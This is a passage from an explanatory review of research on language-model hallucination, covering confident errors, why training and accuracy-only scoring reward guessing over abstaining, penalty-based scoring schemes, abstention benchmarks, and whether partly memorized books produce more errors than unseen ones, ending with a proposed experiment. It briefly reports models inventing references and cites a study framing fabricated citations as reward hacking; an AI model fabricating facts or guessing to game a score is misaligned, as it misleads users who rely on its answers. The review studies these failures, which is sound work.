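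The researchers then put the same question in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, a student named Bob answers questions from a smarter student named Alice. If the model's answer was now wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the second most probable one, and semantic entropy. They called an error certain if the model's certainty passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

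Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were made with certainty. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers.

Errors made with certainty also tended to recur across settings. On one set of trivia questions, Mistral 7B was certain and wrong in both settings on 28% of the facts where it was certain and wrong in at least one. The overlap for randomly chosen errors was about 5%.

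The Alice and Bob setting is weaker evidence than the child's request because it describes Bob as the less able student and tells him to guess. A wrong answer might therefore be a confident prediction of what Bob would write. The child's request contains no such hint, and confident errors appeared there too.

Uncertainty-based detectors miss confident errors because they withhold an answer only when the model is unsure. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, since models are often unsure of those too. Of the methods Simhi and colleagues tested, checking whether repeated answers differ missed the most errors, because it looks for competing answers and in these cases the model usually has only one.

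Training a model as an assistant made its errors more confident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

Opus 4.8 similarly rarely made its mistakes about *Seinfeld* when asked directly, so comparing answers to differently worded questions may reveal errors that repeating one question does not.

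### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that some guessing follows from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They observe that producing only true statements is at least as hard as distinguishing true statements from false ones. Suppose someone uses a model's probabilities to classify statements, half of them true and half false, and misclassifies 10%. The model's own output must then contain errors at least about 20% of the time, apart from correction terms that are usually small.

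Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A model that guesses those dates will nearly always be wrong, because only one of 365 possible dates is correct.

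For *N* training examples, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where the singleton rate is the share of facts seen exactly once and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, *N* = 100 million and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%.

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts never appear there, and the errors can all come from those missing facts. It does not imply that models get facts wrong if they appeared only once, though people often summarize it that way. A model could avoid the minimum error rate by always abstaining, but it would then be badly calibrated in this sense.

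The theorem therefore explains errors about unseen facts better than errors about partly memorized books. Kalai and Vempala note that it gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as references to books and articles. Yet models often invent such references, as GPT-4.1 did for Niimi. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store everything it sees. Limited capacity also seems the more likely explanation for errors about a minor scene in a widely copied novel.

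Later training could teach a model to decline these questions, but most tests don't reward this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who choose the version with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

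### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

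Many school exams penalize wrong answers. Unlike in most earlier tests of models, the model here is told the penalty, so it can guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can test it by comparing right and wrong answers at several confidence targets, without asking the model to state its confidence.

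The 2026 paper reports tests of four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, along with a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The first three columns below are for ordinary questions with no stated penalty. The paper gives accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The last two columns show the score when the prompt stated that penalty.

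| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model. GPT-5's ordinary answers, for example, would have scored only 0.05. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, by as much as 13 points for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it.

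The models did much worse when the penalty for errors was higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They answered many questions for which their chance of being right was well below the stated target. SimpleQA contains unusually hard questions, so the models may be less overconfident on easier ones.

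Zong and colleagues tested a similar scheme, I-CALM, that works entirely through the prompt. The prompt requests the model's confidence, lists scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and includes five principles about honesty and evidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, which means above 70% confidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether its answer would have been right.

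The figures below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasizes little-known subjects. They are calculated from the published attempt rates and errors per answer.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | about 45% | about 52% | about 3% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |

Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain removed most of its errors, but also more than half of its correct answers. I-CALM kept 81% of the correct answers and cut errors by more than half. The effect of the instruction alone varied widely between models, with Llama 3 8B abstaining on 99.8% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 30%.

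For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence and withholding the least confident, as many as I-CALM withheld, gave a slightly lower error rate on the remaining answers than I-CALM did (32.3% compared with 35.5%), although I-CALM's confidence figures were better calibrated. The model also did not fully follow the announced payoffs under I-CALM. It was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, so answering earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining.

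Training with penalties has had mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a rescaled version of the same scoring rule on the model Qwen3-14B. Rewarding the model directly for good decisions produced no consistent improvement. Training a separate component to judge its answers worked better. With this component, the system answered 30.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. With a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, it answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong.

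Terven and colleagues then applied the same component, without retraining, to a second set of questions. It still beat the filter, but it scored worse than always abstaining would have. A system trained to judge when a model's answers to trivia questions are reliable may therefore misjudge the model's answers about novels.

### Benchmarks that count abstentions

SimpleQA records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but developers often publicize only its accuracy figure. They could instead report a net score, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. Under that score, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold may be reasonable for a casual question about a plot, but it is too low for a quotation that someone intends to print.

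AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" alongside accuracy, and the two are easy to misread. The website Live in the Future lists 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5. At that accuracy, the model can get at most 43% of questions wrong, so the website is mistaken when it divides the second figure by the first and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every right one.

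The figures fit together if the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained).

On that reading, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions (43% × 0.86), or about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The site also gives rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Its accuracy figures for those two models are approximate and match their scores on a different index, so they are too uncertain to use in the same calculation. All three companies have since released newer models.

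A rate of this kind measures how often a model answers when it would have done better to abstain. In the invented example with three books, the rate is 5 ÷ 10 = 50% for the thoroughly stored book, 40 ÷ 50 = 80% for the partly stored one and 8 ÷ 98 = 8% for the unseen one. The partly stored book is worst on this measure, as it is on errors per question. But the thoroughly stored book looks much worse than the unseen one, even though the model made fewer errors about it (five compared with eight), because the rate ignores the 90 questions the model answered correctly.

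## Is a partly memorized text riskier than one never seen?

Memorizing part of a book makes a model's answers about it more accurate, but can also make the model less likely to abstain. Whether a partly memorized book leads to more errors than an unseen one depends on which effect is larger. The best evidence comes from studies that count wrong answers and abstentions separately for subjects that models know to different degrees.

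### When more memory means more errors

Let *a* be the attempt rate and *c* the accuracy of the answers a model attempts. Then

errors per question = *a*(1 − *c*).

In the invented example with three books, errors rise fivefold from the unseen book to the partly stored one because *a* grows much faster than 1 − *c* shrinks. From the partly stored book to the thoroughly stored one, *a* hardly changes while 1 − *c* falls from 0.44 to 0.05, so errors drop from 40% of questions to 5%. Errors peak in the middle because the model's tendency to answer rises earlier than its accuracy.

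When a model memorizes more of a text and attempts more questions about it, its errors increase unless its accuracy rises enough to offset the extra attempts. Suppose a model attempts half of the questions about a book and gets 30% of its answers right, so it is wrong on 35% of all questions. If further exposure raises its attempt rate to 60%, its accuracy must rise to about 42% to keep errors from increasing, because at most 0.35 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 58% of its answers can be wrong.

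Another way to split the total separates what a model knows from how readily it guesses:

errors per question = share not answered correctly × share of those that the model answered anyway.

The second factor is the hallucination rate that AA-Omniscience reports. The product is 98% × 8%, or about 8%, for the unseen book, and 50% × 80%, or 40%, for the partly memorized one. Partial memorization roughly halved the number of questions the model could get wrong, but made it about ten times as likely to answer one of them wrongly instead of declining.

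If a model always answers, *a* is 1 and errors per question are 1 − *c*. More memory can then increase errors only by lowering accuracy, which can happen when a model learns a popular false version. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will guess right 25% of the time, while one that has learned the false version may never be right. But a test that forces an answer can't detect errors that occur because a model has become less willing to abstain, since it doesn't allow abstention for any book. The name cloze, the closed-book run of *NovelQA* and the Persian verse completions all have this limitation.

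### Evidence that memory makes answers safer

The most established finding is that models answer questions about popular facts more accurately than questions about obscure ones, which counts against the claim that a partly memorized text is riskier than one never seen. Two 2023 papers showed this, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues) and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues). *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) cites both for the view that models are more likely to make things up about rarer subjects. Accuracy alone can't establish that, since a model that declined every question about an obscure subject would score zero and make no errors.

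More recent work measures exposure directly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy with how often a person or thing appears in the training data of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. It excludes anything with a count of zero, because a zero might only mean that the software failed to recognize a mention. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes the unseen subjects needed to test the central claim.

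De Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested memorized wording more directly in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*. They had nine models each write 75 texts from five kinds of prompt, such as openings for blog posts, factual questions and famous first lines. Five plagiarism detectors checked the texts for copied passages, and human annotators marked factual errors. For GPT-4, the correlation between memorized text and factual errors was −0.98, so errors were rarest where copying was most common. The average over the nine models was −0.45, but the correlation was positive (+0.58) for Galactica, a model for scientific writing.

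The figure for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlations seem to compare the five kinds of prompt, so each would be based on only five points. One kind consisted of well-known openings, such as the first line of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A model that continues by reciting the novel produces a lot of memorized text and makes few factual claims that could be wrong, which would by itself create a negative correlation.

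The study also measured copying in the output, not how well the model knew the subject. When ChatGPT replied with a stock request for more information, the researchers tried again until they got an answer, so the model got no credit for declining. The result is good evidence that copied text contains fewer errors, but it provides little evidence about a model that recognizes a book and then has to write about a scene it can't recite.

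### When models are free to decline

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) come much closer to testing the claim in *Head-to-Tail*. They asked 16 models about 18,000 short factual questions, 3,000 of them about books from the review site Goodreads. The prompt asked for a brief answer or the word "unsure", and showed an example of each. They sorted the books by popularity into three groups, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. The top group contains about 2% of the books, and the bottom group 92%.

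The right and wrong answers below are percentages of all questions. The last two columns follow from them.

| Model and subject | Popularity | Right | Wrong | Attempt rate | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, books | Lowest | 16.9% | 12.0% | 28.9% | 42% |
| GPT-4, books | Middle | 24.3% | 21.8% | 46.1% | 47% |
| GPT-4, books | Highest | 22.8% | 24.4% | 47.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4, films | Lowest | 10.9% | 14.7% | 25.6% | 57% |
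| GPT-4, films | Middle | 55.0% | 16.9% | 71.9% | 24% |
| GPT-4, films | Highest | 59.3% | 14.8% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, books | Lowest | 3.1% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B, books | Middle | 12.9% | 54.4% | 67.3% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B, books | Highest | 15.0% | 52.2% | 67.2% | 78% |

GPT-4 made twice as many errors per question about the most popular books as about the least popular ones. With about 1,000 questions in each group, the difference is far too large to be chance. Most of it arose because GPT-4 answered more of the questions about popular books, but a larger share of those answers was also wrong. Perhaps it skipped the harder questions when a book was obscure but tried them when a book was famous.

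For films, the two effects almost cancel out. GPT-4 answered nearly three times as many questions about the most popular group as about the least popular, and its answers were wrong about a third as often. Errors per question were slightly higher in the middle group, as the central claim predicts, but a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

Llama 2 already attempted 60% of the questions about obscure books, so popularity could not raise that rate much, and its errors fell as popularity rose. An earlier Llama model with 33 billion parameters almost never said "unsure", and its errors across all subjects fell from 88.6% of questions in the least popular group to 72.8% in the most popular. Results on the same questions therefore support the claim for one model and contradict it for another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in whether they can recognize gaps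 in their knowledge.

One of GPT-4's mistakes probably came from confusing two books with the same title. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel also called *Choke*. The correct answer is Stuart Woods.

These results do not establish whether a partly memorized text is riskier than an unseen one. The questions cover catalog facts such as a book's author, which a model can learn without storing any of the book's text. Even the most obscure books on Goodreads cannot be treated as unseen, since their listings and reviews may be in the training data. Popularity is also only an indirect measure of how much of a book a model has memorized.

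Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *HalluLens*. They wrote 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages and sorted the pages into ten levels of prominence. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the questions and got 26.8% of its answers wrong. It declined more often on the most obscure pages, but its errors per answer stayed roughly the same at every level, so it must have made fewer errors per question on the most obscure pages. GPT-4o declined only 4.1% of the questions, so its rate of declining could not fall much on more prominent pages, and it made more errors per answer on obscure pages.

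Longer answers also show the effects of partial knowledge. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models to write about 200 words on randomly chosen people, places and works, including three specific facts about each. Small models often described the wrong subject altogether. Large commercial models usually recognized the subject, but about 40% of their responses were marked wrong on one of the three facts. This resembles a good plot summary with one invented scene, but the scoring overstates the problem because it treats leaving out a fact the same as making one up.

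In that study, two small models with about equal knowledge had very different error rates because one declined to answer far more often. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a recognizable description of the subject for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% and described the wrong thing in 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and described the wrong thing in 58.7%.

### How often models answer about things they have never seen

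The comparison also needs an attempt rate for subjects absent from the training data. For a subject that doesn't exist, every specific answer is false, so *c* is zero and errors per question equal the attempt rate. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 such subjects, including medical terms, festivals, battles and creative works, by recombining parts of real names. They kept only those that did not appear in a training collection of over two trillion tokens.

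Attempt rates differ widely between models. Averaged over the main types of question, Llama 3.1 8B answered as if the invented subject were real 7.3% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. A half-remembered book with errors on 40% of questions, as in the hypothetical example, would be far riskier than an invented subject for Llama or Qwen, but less risky for Gemma.

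The comparison also depends on how the question is worded. The six main models wrongly treated an invented subject as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Someone who asks about a character's motives assumes the book exists, so the higher rate is probably closer to what a reader would encounter.

An invented name differs from an unseen novel, which has true answers and may have an ordinary title. But the models responded to rare real subjects much as they did to invented ones. Across combinations of model and question type, abstention on invented subjects correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare subjects, compared with 0.32 for common ones. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer, and 11 of them still contained a false statement about something related.

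Current models vary just as widely. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models the same multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra declined none of the questions that had a correct option, the Claude models declined 36–49%, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by an average of only five percentage points, far less than it varied between models.

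Letting a model decline to answer may also help more with some subjects than with others. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, found that allowing models to abstain reduced fabrication for every kind of request, and most of all for obscure but real works. If the same is true of books, telling a model in the prompt that it may decline could change which of two books is riskier.

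These results show that the central claim does not hold for all language models. It is plausible for models that usually decline questions about unfamiliar works and answer much more often when they recognize a title, but it is false for models that answer nearly everything, as the Bielik models did.

### Training on facts a model half knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) graded facts by how well a model knew them before further training: highly known, maybe known, weakly known or unknown. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to make errors about things it already knew. Training only on highly known facts did not produce the best model, so examples the model knew less securely were useful.

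The grades in this experiment describe the facts used in the extra training, and the harm came from the unknown ones. The researchers did not compare errors and abstentions on new questions of each grade, so the results are not direct evidence about half-remembered books, although they are sometimes taken to show that half-knowledge is dangerous.

Later studies mostly agree that training on unknown facts increases hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it uses invented facts, which let the researchers control what the model knew. They first taught the model some of the facts, then trained it on questions about both facts it had learned and facts it had not. To see how this training affected existing knowledge, they tested the model on other facts it had learned but that were not in the training questions.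 The model hallucinated more when more of the training questions were about unknown facts.

There is less agreement about which known facts are best for training. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024 that training on widely known facts tends to give higher accuracy than training on less popular ones. Gekhman and colleagues' result suggests that training should not use only the facts a model knows best. The two findings are compatible because a fact can be popular without the model knowing it perfectly.

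Further training can also weaken abstention on particular questions. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* reports that after training rewarded a detail the model had invented, the model became less likely to choose "None of the above" when that detail was among the options. There was no consistent change on questions kept out of the training. The model had stored a specific falsehood rather than becoming more willing to guess in general.

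### Missing knowledge and disturbed knowledge

A study from October 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separates errors in which the knowledge seems to be missing from errors in which the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. The researchers took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in different wordings, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness. None of the changes added a hint. They then sorted the questions as follows:

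- If the model ever gave the correct answer, the original error was a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know that it was Noah.
- If the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once, the question counted as *expressed uncertainty*.
- If the model was never right and never expressed doubt, the error was a *confabulation*.

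The researchers did this first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| "I don't know" also invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Confabulations almost disappeared when the model could say it didn't know. Among the questions it never got right, the share on which it expressed doubt at least once rose from about 5% (2 ÷ 38) to 89% (32 ÷ 36). Semantic illusions seem not to have changed. If errors about unseen books are mostly confabulations and errors about half-remembered books are mostly semantic illusions, then inviting the model to abstain would remove most errors about unseen books and leave the others in place, as the central claim predicts.

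However, the semantic illusions are stable largely because of how they are defined. One correct answer is enough to put a question in that group, even if the model said "I don't know" to every other version. Adding an instruction can therefore move a question into the group but never out of it, so the figure could only stay at 62% or rise. Testing the claim would require knowing how often the model expressed doubt on these questions, which the table doesn't show.

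The group also includes some lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each of 30 independent attempts would succeed at least once 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Gemma answered the median question in this group correctly in only 17% of wordings, and Llama in only 13%.

The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to correct its answers fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2–4% of the confabulations. The few confabulations that remained after models were invited to abstain were especially hard to catch, and detectors missed half of them. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about something it has probably never learned, even when it is allowed to decline.

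Obscurity doesn't clearly explain errors about known facts either. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) checked 200 such errors and found no significant link between the type of error and the subject's popularity. In a broader comparison, lower popularity was only weakly associated with failing to retrieve a fact the model knew.

### An experiment that could settle the question

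A direct test of the claim would vary how often a model sees a book, then count its wrong answers and abstentions. No experiment found so far does this for whole books, but several studies supply parts of the method. The experiment with book passages inserted up to 256 times shows how to control repetition. *FictionalQA* shows how to use invented events, though its withheld events also show why unseen controls must not resemble the training texts too closely.

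Two further studies use shorter invented material. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses single facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, each with several paraphrases for training. Separate tests check whether the model can produce the fact, confirm it and reject a false alternative. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses 100 fictional people, with 40 training sentences about each. To control the strength of a misleading association, the researchers vary how many of each person's 40 sentences link them to a particular institution, from 2 to 28. But the test question supplies both candidates' biographies, so it doesn't measure closed-book recall.

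A decisive experiment could begin with 120 invented novels whose plots and characters do not overlap. The researchers would randomly assign ten novels to each cell of this table.

| Copies of the text in training | No reviews | 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unseen | Famous title, unseen text |
| 1 | 10 novels | 10 novels |
| 4 | 10 novels | 10 novels |
| 16 | 10 novels | 10 novels |
| 64 | 10 novels | 10 novels |
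| 256 | 10 novels | 10 novels |

The reviews would mention the title and main characters often but never describe the scenes used in the test, so they would make the title familiar without teaching the model the answers. If familiarity itself makes a model more likely to answer, the model should attempt a larger share of questions about novels with reviews than about those without, even when it has never seen the text.

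The researchers would also remove a few randomly chosen chapters from every training copy, so they can be sure that some scenes from a familiar book are missing. If they only tested what the model remembers afterward, the passages it failed to store might also be the ones with the hardest questions. They can then compare the model's answers about the removed scenes with its answers about randomly chosen chapters of the unseen novels.

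For the remaining chapters, they would check whether the model had stored each passage that a question depends on. They would use extraction probability to test for the wording and an encoding test like the one used for WikiProfile to test for the content. The results would show whether an error came from a missing passage or from a failure to recall a stored one.

Each novel would need about 50 questions, which gives 1,000 for each number of copies. Answers about the same novel are likely to be right or wrong together, so the analysis should compare novels rather than individual questions.

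The model would answer in its own words, first with no mention of abstaining and then with permission to abstain. Multiple choice would be a riskier format because the options themselves could affect how often the model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option sharply raised abstention in some models, and that the presence of an extra option mattered more than its content. A third run would require an answer to every question, to show how the model would have answered the ones it had declined. For every answer, the researchers would record token probability, stated confidence, hedges and agreement between repeated attempts.

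Models trained on the same novels should be given at least two kinds of assistant training, one that rewards abstaining when uncertain and one that rewards only correct answers. If the claim is right, the first model will make few errors per question about unseen novels, more at some intermediate number of copies, and fewer again as it learns the full text. The extra errors should come mainly from questions about scenes it has not stored, and most should be confident. The second model's errors should fall steadily as the number of copies increases, because it will already be guessing about novels it has never seen.

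If errors fall steadily in both models, even though the first one often declines questions about unseen novels, the claim is wrong for texts like these. If errors rise only for novels with many reviews, the danger comes more from a familiar title than from a partly stored text. A rise without reviews would suggest that the fragments themselves make a model overconfident. The researchers could test whether a rival version adds to the problem by putting a false account of one scene in half of the reviews, then comparing errors about that scene with errors about an equally obscure scene that has no false account.
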